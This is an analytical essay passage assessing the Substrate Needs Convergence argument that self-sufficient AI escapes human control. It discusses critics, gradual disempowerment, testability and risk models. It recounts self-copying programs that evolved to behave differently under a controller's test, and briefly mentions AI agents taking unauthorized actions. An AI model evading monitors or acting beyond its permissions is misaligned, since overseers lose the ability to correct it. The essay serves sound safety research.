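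### Sacred cows and toilet training

If people sometimes hold back without any physical need to, an AI might too. The critic Mitchell Porter gave the Hindu taboo on eating cows and toilet training as examples of such restraint. Parents teach children not to foul the house, and he thought designers might give an individual AI a similar instinct against polluting the Earth.

Ellen gave many reasons why a child differs from self-sufficient machinery. Children depend on adults to survive, so evolution has shaped them to listen to instruction. When they hurt others, the others punish them. Using a toilet protects the child's own family from disease. A child who refuses to use one makes a small, local mess, and children stop growing when they reach adult size. She argued that none of this would be true of the machinery. It would gain nothing by leaving the Earth's resources alone, it could keep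 adding parts, and its mistakes could affect the whole planet.

Porter replied that alignment research exists to design in such features where evolution hasn't provided them. Ellen agreed that this is its purpose, but denied that the features would last once selection was acting on machinery that kept changing its own code and hardware. He also objected to the word "incentive", because in his view machines would need no motive to drift toward what their hardware requires, just as small dinosaurs had no motive for turning the filaments on their arms into feathers.

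Besides noting that cows share people's physical needs, Ellen wrote that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is short by evolutionary standards, and that some people in India do slaughter or export cattle. He added that people who eat meat stop growing, while machines that consumed the living world could keep expanding. He also argued that restraint among machines would have to hold at "virtually 100% rates", because a few defectors could kill everyone.

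The age of Hinduism is a poor objection, since SNC is about hundreds of years and the taboo has lasted much longer. Another participant made a better objection, that the taboo works as a kind of welfare because a poor family with no land can still keep a cow if it is free to graze elsewhere. The anthropologist Marvin Harris similarly argued in the 1960s that living cattle were worth more to Indian farmers than beef, because they pulled ploughs and produced milk and dung for fuel. If so, the cows aren't a clear case of restraint without need.

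One clearer case is the kākāpō, a flightless parrot with only a couple of hundred birds left. New Zealand pays rangers to look after it, though nobody's survival depends on it. This is cheap compared with giving up a major industry, and many other species have died out through neglect. Still, it shows that people can protect something because they value it, even if they don't need it.

Ellen's demand for near-perfect restraint is the more serious challenge. A society doesn't need every member to be honest if the honest ones can stop the thieves, so a population of AIs might tolerate some defectors too. Ellen would answer that the other AIs couldn't detect all the dangerous ones in time. But that repeats step 5, so the argument now rests on the limits of control and much less on the difference in substrate. Porter said he could easily imagine simple worlds where such control succeeds, and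 asked what makes it impossible in this one. Ellen answered with his inequality between control and selection. He also reported that some other readers had found Porter's comments clarifying and thought the inequality "more asserted than proven".

### An AI that needs people

The commenter who questioned the relative strengths also proposed a way to remove the difference. If dependence restrains people, an aligned AI could make itself dependent on human survival. It could install a mechanism that disables it when its existence stops being safe for humans. Separate systems could monitor humanity and shut the AI down if something bad happened, and the AI would know this in advance.

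Petillo had already considered a related idea, in which an AI refuses to automate some of the work that keeps it running and so still needs human workers. He objected that somebody else would build an AI without this restriction, which would make the safe one irrelevant. The safe AI could try to stop its rivals, but Petillo thought it would then face a trade-off between power and integrity. He argued that people want advanced AI for very large tasks, and that an AI capable of those tasks has to be complex, which makes it harder to control.

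Petillo was more conciliatory when the commenter brought up the shutdown mechanism. He granted that an AI's values have a real influence and that its security systems would probably defeat human hackers. He wanted readers to understand what kind of problem those systems would face, so that people could then investigate the strengths on each side instead of assuming them. The proposal therefore remains possible, which is enough to cast doubt on any claim of proof.

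A shutdown mechanism has to detect harm before it can act, so it might catch a massacre but miss a toxin that slowly lowers fertility over two centuries. Needing human workers is closer to biological dependence, because the machinery would stop without them even if nobody had noticed a problem. But an AI could need workers without needing them to be free or happy, and it might need only a few thousand. Both kinds of dependence are also easier to remove than the need for food, which people can't redesign their bodies to live without. An AI that builds its own parts might replace its workers, or lose its monitors through the drift that Ellen describes.

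Competition is a problem for both designs. An agreement that binds the rivals, like the one on ozone-destroying chemicals, could remove much of the disadvantage, but the people or AIs enforcing it would have to catch violators quickly.

### Institutions that need people

Human institutions depend on people for labor and cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this is a large part of why economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do, and that AI could end this dependence without a sudden takeover.

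They distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions on their side. One is explicit, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is implicit and comes from institutions' need for people. Businesses make what consumers want because consumers have money, and most consumers get that money by working. In the United States, wages and other payments for labor make up about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. If AI did most of the work, ordinary people would earn much less from working, and businesses would have less reason to serve them.

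States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that taxes its citizens' earnings benefits when they are educated and productive. Even a dictator needs police who will obey, and the police may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. AI could replace the taxpayers with automated companies and the police with machines. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and so need their citizens' consent less.

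Culture's dependence on people tends to limit harmful beliefs, much as a shrinking fish stock limits overfishing. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems could spread ideas to one another, a harmful ideology could thrive even if the people who held it did not, or perhaps even if no people held it.

These changes could reinforce one another. Suppose a government responds to mass unemployment by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People can eat, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs them. The paper calls this a shifted burden. People might stay comfortable but lose their influence or, in a worse outcome, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy until some can't afford to live.

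Unlike SNC, this argument doesn't require self-sufficient machinery or incompatible chemistry, and the paper describes a substantial risk, while SNC's defenders claim a necessity. It also improves on Petillo's contrast in one respect, because workers, taxpayers and soldiers, unlike nature, can withdraw their help before a disaster, so institutions are harmed sooner.

But dependence on people protects only the people an institution needs, and sometimes not even them. Slave owners depended completely on the labor of people they treated with great cruelty. Dependence on people also does little for the biosphere, since voters and workers often want the growth that damages it. Civilization could therefore serve people alive today fairly well and still be on a bad ecological course.

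### Objections and early evidence

The oil comparison is the paper's most concrete evidence, and it is mixed. Many oil-rich states are autocracies, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. In a 2011 paper, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that oil wealth didn't generally make them less democratic. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens little say but generous benefits, so losing influence doesn't always mean losing welfare. But even those governments need human soldiers and officials, so they don't show what a state that needed nobody would do. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and evidence beyond the rentier states.

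Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, liked the point about culture but doubted the overall argument. He thought it was convincing only if AI is misaligned or a few people seize power. If AIs do what their owners want, people who own capital can have AIs invest it for them and stay rich, and leaders who notice power slipping away can change the AIs' goals.

Kulveit answered that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Another defender of the paper said that someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, while a pensioner who loses their pension might. Kulveit also suggested that formal ownership can stop giving the owner real control. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king no longer decides how to spend it. A critic replied that British kings did not lose their power gradually or quietly, since Charles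 I was executed and Parliament's side drove out James II. That is a fair correction, and it suggests that people might resist when they see themselves losing power. But the commoners who opposed the king were able to fight, and people facing an automated state might not be.

Jedlička's main criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback that makes the danger worse but leaves out resistance that would slow it, such as protest, political conflict and changes in how people see AI. He says the society it describes therefore slides toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". This slightly overstates the problem, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and they answer that companies and states would use their growing power to weaken opposition. But Jedlička is right that they say much more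 about how resistance could fail than about how it could succeed. SNC has the same imbalance, as does any prediction of civilization's doom that lists only the pressures toward growth.

The first large empirical follow-up, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks at individuals. It analyzes 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. They used an automated tool to look for conversations that might distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of the worst cases, users asked for word-for-word romantic messages over dozens of exchanges and apparently sent them,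 and a few later regretted it.

Moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though the change may partly reflect who was submitting feedback. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. In this small example, feedback fails at the detection step because people approved of something that may have been harming them. Developers who trained on that approval could make the problem worse.

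The study doesn't test whether institutions neglect people they no longer need. To test this, researchers would have to find out whether governments listen less to voters as more of their revenue comes from AI companies, or whether businesses serve ordinary customers worse as labor's share of income falls. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy as a start. No government yet gets most of its income from AI, so the most important part of their argument remains a prediction.

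## Whether the reply makes the argument impossible to test

Critics of SNC point to systems that have lasted. The body keeps most of its cells in line, governments have slowed the damage to the ozone layer, and civilization has had nuclear weapons for about 80 years without destroying itself. Someone who accepts the parallel between AI and civilization can answer each time that the system hasn't failed *yet*. If that answer is always allowed, failed systems count as evidence for step 5 but lasting ones never count against it, so no observation could show the argument is wrong.

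This charge is serious, but the problem comes more from the word "yet" than from the acceptance reply. In one respect, the reply makes SNC easier to test. Nobody has built self-sufficient machinery, so a theory that covers only such machinery can't be checked against any existing case. A defender who applies the same law to civilization gives critics a case they can observe today, provided the defender also names a deadline.

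### Why a deadline matters

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a scientific theory has to rule something out. "All swans are white" rules out black swans, so a single one refutes it. Popper admired Einstein's theory of gravity because it predicted how far the Sun would bend starlight, and astronomers who measured the bending in 1919 could have found a different value. He contrasted it with the psychology of Alfred Adler, which seemed to him to explain any behavior at all. It could explain both a man drowning a child and a man dying to save one by saying that he was proving he dared to do it.

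"Every system eventually destroys itself" is hard to test because it combines "every" with "at some time". Nobody could refute it without watching one system forever, or confirm it without watching every system fail. "Everyone dies eventually" has the same form, but "nobody lives past 150" doesn't, because a single person aged 151 would refute it.

A claim that something will eventually happen can still be good science if it comes with a rate. Physicists think every carbon-14 atom will decay at some point, and an atom that has lasted 50,000 years doesn't contradict them. But they also give a rate: half the atoms in any sample decay within about 5,700 years. A gram of fresh charcoal contains tens of billions of these atoms, and about 14 of them decay every minute, so the rate is easy to check. We have only one human civilization to observe, which is like having a single atom, so watching it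 for a while tells us little about how likely it is to cause its own catastrophe in a given period.

### What a rescue has to predict

Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague in London, thought that scientists are often right to keep a theory after a prediction fails. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle looked there and found Neptune. Le Verrier later tried to explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan close to the Sun. Astronomers searched for decades without finding it, and Einstein's theory of general relativity eventually explained the orbit without an extra planet.

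Lakatos called a series of changes to a theory "progressive" if it led to new predictions and some of them came true. He called it "degenerating" if the changes only protected the theory from evidence against it.

"Civilization is doomed too" is an added assumption of this kind, since it protects step 5 from the reductio. To be more like Neptune than Vulcan, it should lead people to look for something they wouldn't otherwise expect. SNC suggests a candidate. If growth-seeking parts escape control faster than people can add it, the problems people fix should keep coming back in new forms, and each repair should take more resources and last less time. But SNC's defenders don't seem to have turned this into a prediction with numbers.

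Ellen did better when a critic asked why failures in an automated system should build up until they kill people, when people and machines in real chip factories notice errors and correct them. Instead of answering that the factories hadn't failed yet, Ellen argued that only fairly safe factories last, because a factory needs workers, builders and suppliers, who will stay away if it harms them too much. Machinery that needed no people, he argued, would be free of this constraint.

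That answer implies that mines and factories should become more harmful to people nearby as they employ fewer workers, unless regulators step in. People could check this long before anyone builds a self-sufficient AI. But the answer is a version of the disanalogy reply, so it can't be used to defend the acceptance reply against the charge that it makes the argument impossible to test.

### Whether a proof could replace a test

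A defender might object that Popper and Lakatos were writing about empirical theories, and that nobody tests an impossibility theorem by waiting. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no method using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge can divide every angle into three equal parts. Mathematicians check the proof rather than say that nobody has succeeded yet. If defenders had a proof of step 5, their ability to explain away every lasting system would not count against the argument.

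But a theorem about the physical world also needs true premises. Perpetual motion, Ellen's favorite comparison, is impossible because of the laws of thermodynamics, which physicists accept after very many experiments. Ellen agrees. In the comments under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, he wrote that the reasoning has to be formally valid and also match how real physical systems work. So if there were a proof, people would test its premises instead of its conclusion. That would still help a great deal, because they could do it without waiting for centuries.

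The theorem also has to prove what step 5 claims, which is that even enough control for humans to survive is impossible. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Programmers can still show that many particular programs stop, and they can choose to write only programs of that kind. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* uses limits such as incompleteness and incomputability to argue that nobody can completely control a superintelligence, where complete control means full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. That may well be true, but it is a much weaker claim than step 5's, and people have never had complete control over an airline or a city either.

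Roman Yampolskiy sets a similarly high standard in the reconstruction of his views in *Why They Disagree*. He compares guaranteeing permanent safety to writing the most complex software ever made with no bugs, then keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Nobody has done that, but most bugs in large programs do little harm, so the argument also needs the premise that one of them would be fatal. Yampolskiy adds that people can recover from a cyberattack but not from extinction. This explains why one fatal error would be enough, but not why one has to happen.

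### The dispute over the missing proof

When a reader asked for the proof of step 5, Ellen replied in part by asking whether the reader would recognize a proof if a philosopher covered a whiteboard with unfamiliar symbols and called it one. He wrote that conversations usually fail unless the other person spends at least a fifth as much time on the argument as he spends explaining it. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* says it took eight hours of conversation to convey the model to Anders Sandberg. It asks applicants not to look for flaws before they understand the model, and admits that it can't give them good evidence in advance that the effort will be worthwhile.

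Some correct proofs take experts years to absorb. Other mathematicians took about three years to verify Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces. But Perelman had posted his proof online in ordinary mathematical language, so they could check it. Readers of SNC were asked for the same patience without a proof in a form they could check.

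In another LessWrong discussion, a critic said that Landry's arguments had the classic signs of crankery, including invented jargon, the claim of a proof without any formal mathematics, and appeals to famous theorems by Gödel and others. The critic also quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had read some of the material and thought "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery".

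Ellen replied that he had never claimed a *mathematical* proof, only that Landry had reasoned formally in his own notation. He said the famous theorems were comparisons meant to help readers, and that he and Landry had stopped using the word "proof" because it misled people. He thought Christiano had misread one statement of the conclusion and dismissed the whole project because of it. He also asked why Sandberg would be working with a crank.

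The critic then conceded that superficial signs can't show that an argument is worthless, and didn't expect a paper by Landry and Sandberg to be crankery. The critic guessed that they would prove something true but only slightly relevant to AI, because the proof would rest on overly strong premises.

That seems a fair guess. The argument's odd formatting doesn't settle whether it's right, and neither does Sandberg's interest, since researchers often study conjectures they doubt. The project's aim was also narrower than many readers may have realized. It left for later work the claim that an AI's uncontrolled effects would converge on extinction, so even a successful theorem would have covered only part of SNC.

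Some critics claim too much as well. One commenter on Ellen's *The Control Problem* insisted that an aligned AI could design a successor whose copies would be corrupted "approximately 0 times until heat death" (when the universe runs out of usable energy). Ellen rightly answered that the burden of proof was on the commenter, but SNC's defenders bear the same burden. Without a theorem, they need evidence, and what counts as evidence depends on when the disaster is supposed to happen.

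### Infinite time and 500 years

A commenter under Petillo's summary guessed that the proofs were correct but relied on infinite time, in which everything possible happens. The commenter thought the more relevant question was whether the disaster would happen before the heat death of the universe. Petillo replied that the arguments he was summarizing "do not posit infinite time passing" or timescales too long to matter.

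Ellen's position is less clear, because his "long term" is infinite in theory but only decades to centuries in practice. A proof about infinite time wouldn't establish anything about centuries. For example, if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin every year, ruin is certain over infinite time, but the chance of ruin within 500 years is only one in two million.

Even people sympathetic to SNC have noticed this. One commenter thought the convergence might be inevitable eventually, but that people could perhaps accept it if it took long enough. Another agreed, and hoped somebody would study whether the process could be slowed until the problem was more or less solved.

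David Thorstad discusses a related confusion in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). He criticizes calculations of the value of preventing extinction that focus on cumulative risk, the chance of catastrophe over a very long time, instead of the risk in each period. "Civilization will eventually destroy itself" is a claim about cumulative risk, so it is compatible with almost any level of danger this century.

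### What 80 years of survival shows

If the hazard rate is a constant *h* per year, the chance of surviving *T* years is

e^(−hT)

where e is about 2.718. The table applies this to the roughly 80 years since the first nuclear weapons, and to the 500 years that Landry gives as an upper limit for machinery to cause extinction.

| Hazard rate per year | Chance of surviving 80 years | Chance of surviving 500 years |
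|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 45% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% |

Eighty years of survival is strong evidence against a rate of 5 percent a year, because a civilization facing that rate would probably be gone by now. But it favors 0.1 percent over 1 percent only by about two to one. Someone who began by thinking those two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 67 percent. That is a small change, considering that civilization is almost certain to be ruined within 500 years at the higher rate and more likely than not to survive that long at the lower one. Survival would favor the lower rate by 20 to 1 only after a total of about 330 years.

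So the critic can't infer much from the fact that civilization is still here. But the defender's claim can't be tested if it is merely that *h* is above zero, because that fits every possible record. If civilization lasted a million years, the defender could say that the yearly risk was one in a hundred million, which would make surviving that long 99 percent likely. To make a testable claim, the defender has to put a lower limit on *h*.

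SNC's defenders would probably reject the constant rate, since they expect damage to accumulate. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily to 1 percent a year after 500 years. The chance of surviving the first 80 years is then 94 percent, but the chance of surviving all 500 is only 8 percent. If the hazard rises this way, we should expect to survive the early years without catastrophe, just as we expect a 20-year-old to be healthy even though people age. But doctors can detect aging before a patient dies by measuring blood pressure and bone density. Defenders who expect the hazard to rise should likewise be able to say which measurements ought to be getting worse.

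### Whether survivors can trust their own record

The selection effect that weakens the evidence from life's long record could also distort estimates of extinction risk. It resembles survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that survived.

In *Anthropic shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) applied this idea to asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. They argue that the worst events can be missing from the Earth's record because observers could not have arisen after them, so counting past disasters underestimates the danger.

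For example, suppose there are 1,000 planets with life. A catastrophe strikes half of them, and nine times out of ten it prevents observers from ever appearing. Observers therefore appear on 550 planets, the 500 that escaped and 50 that recovered. Of these, 91 percent have a clean record, although the risk was 50 percent. If the risk had been 10 percent, observers would have appeared on 910 planets, and 99 percent of those would have a clean record. Observers are almost as likely to find a clean record when the risk is 50 percent as when it is 10 percent, so they seem to learn very little about the risk from it.

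But people can also treat their own existence as evidence, along with the clean record. Observers find a clean record on 900 planets in the safe case and only 500 in the dangerous case, so the evidence favors the safe case by 1.8 to 1. The ratio would be the same if catastrophes never prevented observers from appearing. When catastrophes do prevent observers from appearing, the clean record becomes uninformative, but it also becomes surprising that anyone exists to read it, and the two effects cancel.

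Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the shadow doesn't bias estimates from the historical record the way survivorship bias does. A 2022 forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, had already concluded that simply counting past disasters is probably fine. Its author added that he might be missing something, since so many smart people accept the shadow.

The dispute makes little difference to the argument about civilization. People should ignore the two-to-one evidence from 80 years without extinction if the shadow is real, and can keep it otherwise. The shadow also affects very little of the evidence about collapse, because a collapse leaves survivors who can write about it. A defender who relies on the shadow only weakens the critic's evidence, because the fact that nobody could have observed an extinction is no reason to think one is coming.

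A longer record gives much tighter limits, but on the risk of natural extinction rather than self-caused catastrophe. In a 2019 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated an upper limit on that risk using only the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. They concluded that survivorship bias was unlikely to change their result much.

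Humanity's survival for 200,000 years can't settle whether civilization will destroy itself, because for nearly all of that time nobody had nuclear weapons, industrial chemicals or engineered viruses. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their limits don't apply to dangers our ancestors never faced.

### A rival theory with measurable conditions

SNC's defenders think selection must eventually work against people. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask under what conditions it would. In their mathematical model, an AI lineage (a group of systems that share the same software and infrastructure) divides its activity between helping people and copying itself. Helping slows its growth, but sometimes a failure hits the whole lineage at once, and people can restore some of its members. If people mostly restore the ones that have helped them, helping works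 as insurance, and selection can favor it even though none of the AIs in the model care about people.

When people offer only repairs, selection favors a helpful share of activity equal to

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each generation and *c* is the growth that an AI gives up by helping. The accuracy with which people direct repairs to helpful AIs is *s*, where 50 percent is no better than chance, and *a* is the AIs' ability to repair themselves, relative to what people can do for them.

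Suppose that *p* is 2 percent and *c* is 10 percent, as in one of Lo and Zhao's illustrations. If the AIs can't repair themselves, selection favors some help only when people's accuracy is above about 86 percent. If people are perfectly accurate, help disappears once the AIs' repair capacity reaches about 20 percent of people's. Human survival may require more help than this minimum. If a tenth of all AI activity had to be helpful for people to survive, the limits would tighten to about 92 percent accuracy and 10 percent self-repair.

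The model partly supports SNC. If AIs can grow quickly enough without people and the helpful share is too small, the human population shrinks to nothing. This can happen even if the AIs' technology doesn't improve, because a growing number of AIs spreads a limited supply of human help more thinly. But Lo and Zhao's result depends on quantities that researchers could try to measure, and for other values, both populations keep growing. SNC's defenders don't name any conditions under which people would be safe from self-sufficient AI.

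The model has weaknesses too. It is very simple, nobody has measured its quantities in real AI systems, and its extinction results also describe what happens as time goes to infinity. But researchers could test its thresholds in finite time by running populations of competing programs, varying how accurately an operator rewards the helpful ones, and checking whether help disappears where the formula predicts.

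### What would count for and against

According to Ellen, a direct test of whether self-sufficient AI is safe would be to build it and keep watching, generation after generation, whether people are dying. He rightly says that nobody should run this experiment. But a theory that is too dangerous to test in full can still have consequences that people can test safely.

With a deadline, the claim about civilization might be that it will collapse through its own actions within 500 years, whatever people do. The claim about AI might be that self-sufficient machinery will kill everyone within 500 years of its creation, whatever its designers intended. The table lists observations relevant to each claim.

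| Case | Would count for | Would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Civilization, over the next few decades | Environmental treaties break down sooner each time, and the cost of limiting damage grows faster than the economy | Emissions fall, crossed planetary boundaries return to safe levels, and the cost of keeping them there stays steady |
| Civilization, over 500 years | Collapse in spite of serious, well-funded efforts to prevent it | Survival with growth under control |
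| AI, before it is self-sufficient | In contained experiments, growth-seeking programs escape every controller, and larger systems are harder to control | A constant share of a system's resources keeps such programs in check as the system grows |
| AI, after it is self-sufficient | Air, water or temperature keep moving away from what people need while the AIs try to stop it | Machinery runs for centuries and conditions stay survivable |

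In the 500-year tests, survival past the deadline would refute a claim that ruin was unavoidable within that time. Collapse, like the ruin of the second farming valley, would support the claim but not prove it.

The contained experiments are the most practical, and researchers have already come across something like them by accident. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, collects results from computer simulations of evolution. In one case, Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. After a while, the programs started getting faster anyway, because they had evolved to stop copying themselves in response to the test environment's inputs.

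Ofria changed the test so that its inputs matched the normal environment. The programs then evolved to use their speed-up randomly, only some of the time, so some of them passed. He finally stopped them by tracking each lineage's copying speed in the main environment and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

The first two rounds look just like SNC. As Ellen would expect, selection favored programs that slipped through gaps in the controller's measurements, though no program intended to deceive anyone. But in the third round the controller succeeded by measuring what it was trying to control, in the environment where it needed that control. Ofria was also far more intelligent than the programs and stood outside their world, advantages that an AI might not have over its own parts. Researchers could repeat the experiment with controllers that are themselves programs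 in the population, and see whether they still succeed as the population grows.

The unauthorized actions that AI agents took in 2026 don't test SNC's long-run claim, because those agents depended on hardware that people built and maintained. The claim is about the effects of selection over many generations of machinery that doesn't depend on people.

It is also uncertain when such machinery will exist. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra gives better-than-even odds that AI will be self-sufficient within ten years. Even if that happens, the 500-year deadline for AI wouldn't arrive until the 2500s. She also suggests forecasting weaker milestones, such as how many people it takes to keep a given number of AIs running and how much expertise those people need. Researchers could track both as they fall and check whether the machinery becomes more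 harmful to people as it needs fewer of them.

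## What the reply implies for what to do about AI

Most warnings about AI assume that civilization would have a good chance of lasting without it. Someone who accepts that civilization is headed for catastrophe anyway can't assume this, so they have less to lose by building AI.

Let *u* be the chance that civilization destroys itself if nobody builds advanced AI, and let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if somebody does. For a person who cares only about survival, not building is better when *u* is less than *a*.

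| Case | *u* | *a* | Chance of survival without AI | Chance of survival with AI | Better for survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 70% | 0% | Don't build |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 40% | 60% | Build |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% | Neither |

Case 1 fits someone who accepts SNC and gives the disanalogy reply. Case 2 fits someone who doubts SNC, expects civilization to fail on its own, and hopes AI will prevent that. Case 3 fits someone who accepts both SNC and the necessity form.

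In case 3, civilization ends in catastrophe with or without AI, and only the timing differs. If the yearly risk of catastrophe is constant, the average wait is one divided by that risk. A risk of 0.2 percent a year without AI and 2 percent with it would give average waits of 500 and 50 years. About 130 million babies are born each year, so at that pace the extra 450 years would mean about 58 billion more lives. Anyone who values those lives has a strong reason not to build AI. But this conclusion depends on the rates, and the same reasoning would favor building an AI that prevented wars and epidemics for centuries before it drifted.

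### How acceptance changes the comparison

For someone certain of SNC, *a* is 1, so building AI can never improve the odds of survival. Accepting that human civilization is also headed for catastrophe only reduces what people gain by not building AI. If *u* rises from 0.3 to 0.9, that gain falls from 70 percentage points to 10.

Most people who take SNC seriously aren't certain of it, so it matters to them why *u* is high. Suppose a reader gives step 5 a 50 percent chance of being true and, if it is false, puts *u* at 10 percent and *a* at 20 percent. If step 5 applies only to AI, the chance of survival is 90 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. If step 5 applies to every system, including civilization, the chance is 45 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The advantage of abstaining falls from 50 percentage points to 5, because if step 5 is true of every system, catastrophe happens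 with or without AI.

The comparison also has to use the same kind of catastrophe on both sides, either collapse or extinction. Suppose that without AI the chance of collapse is 60 percent and the chance of extinction is 5 percent, and that AI brings a 40 percent chance of extinction. Someone who set *u* to 60 percent in the model would build AI, accepting a large risk of extinction to avoid a disaster that people would probably survive.

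### A permanent limit on AI

Petillo and Ellen want nobody to build self-sufficient AI. According to the summary of *Substrate Needs Convergence*, this is the only way to be safe from AGI. Many other people who want to slow AI down hope to use the extra time to make it safe. In *Lenses of Control*, Petillo instead puts international coordination first. He wants clear limits on what developers may build, regulations that enforce those limits, and a public that demands them. The limits could change as scientists learn more, but he intends them to mark a "permanent boundary".

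WillPetillo also gives a reason to act early. In a comment, he considers an aligned superintelligence that discovers SNC is true and decides to shut itself down. If it is still in a laboratory, it may only have to persuade its operators that building it was a bad idea. If it has already spread around the world, shutting down could make things worse, because the parts that are hardest to switch off would survive.

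Landry thinks people would lose little from a ban. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said that narrow AI has real benefits but that the benefits of AGI are an illusion, because an AGI would not act for people's sake for long.

If SNC is false, though, a permanent ban might deprive people of a great deal, including cures for diseases and help against other dangers. A ban with no end date makes sense only if nothing people could learn would bring *a* below *u*. Petillo's willingness to move the lines partly answers this objection, but he would need to say what evidence would move them. He could reasonably start with the contained experiments on self-copying programs.

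### Redesigning institutions first

Landry and Schmachtenberger both want people to get better at making decisions together, so they can handle powerful technology of any kind. Landry also works on this at a small scale. Rutt mentioned an earlier interview about Landry's method for groups of 15 people or fewer to organize complex projects.

In the model, better institutions would lower *u* directly. They could also lower *a*, because developers who weren't racing each other could take more care. Improving institutions is the only one of the four strategies that addresses the competition that makes technologies obligatory. It is also a sensible response to the tendency form, since a civilization on a bad course needs better steering whether or not anyone builds AI.

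Reforming institutions takes a long time. Two world wars led six European countries to agree to pool their coal and steel in 1951, but the European Union didn't exist until 1993. If Ajeya Cotra is right that AI will probably be self-sufficient within ten years, people will have to deal with it using more or less the institutions they have now. A temporary limit on AI could give reformers more time, so the first two strategies work better together than alone.

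### Building AI as a rescue

For the third strategy, *a* has to include whatever other dangers remain after people build AI:

a = q + (1 − q)ku

Here *q* is the chance that the AI itself causes the catastrophe, and *k* is the share of the other danger that remains if the AI doesn't cause one. If *u* is 30 percent and AI would remove all the other danger, so that *k* is zero, building it improves the odds of survival as long as *q* is below 30 percent. If AI would remove only half the other danger, so that *k* is one half, *q* has to be below about 18 percent.

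Someone who believes the universal form of step 5 can't use this strategy. If no system can have enough control, an AI can't save civilization from itself, so *k* is 1 and *a* is never lower than *u*. Only the forecast form supports a rescue, because it allows that something could still change the outcome.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs a one-time risk from launching AI against other dangers that accumulate every year. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of a successful launch by the same proportion as another year of waiting would lower the chance of surviving until then. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and halves every ten years, and that a successful AI would end all other dangers. If those dangers total 0.1 percent a year, the best time to launch is after about 38 years, when the AI risk has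 fallen to 1.4 percent. If they total 1 percent a year, it is after less than seven years, when the AI risk is still nearly 13 percent. A gloomier view of civilization can therefore justify accepting a much higher risk from AI. Binder was surprised at how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, goes much further. He also compares AI to risky surgery for a fatal condition, but the condition is mostly ordinary death. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, all of whom will die without a medical breakthrough. In the model's terms, *u* is already 1 for each of them.

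He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would let them stay as healthy as 20-year-olds, with a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it now raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent.

Bostrom doesn't conclude that people should launch at 97 percent, because waiting could make AI safer. His timing formula implies launching once the risk has fallen to

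(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s)

where m₀ is today's yearly risk of death (1 in 40), m₁ is the risk after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and *s* is the yearly rate at which safety work reduces the risk from AI. If each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, the threshold is about 19 percent. Starting from a risk of 50 percent, people would wait a little over nine years.

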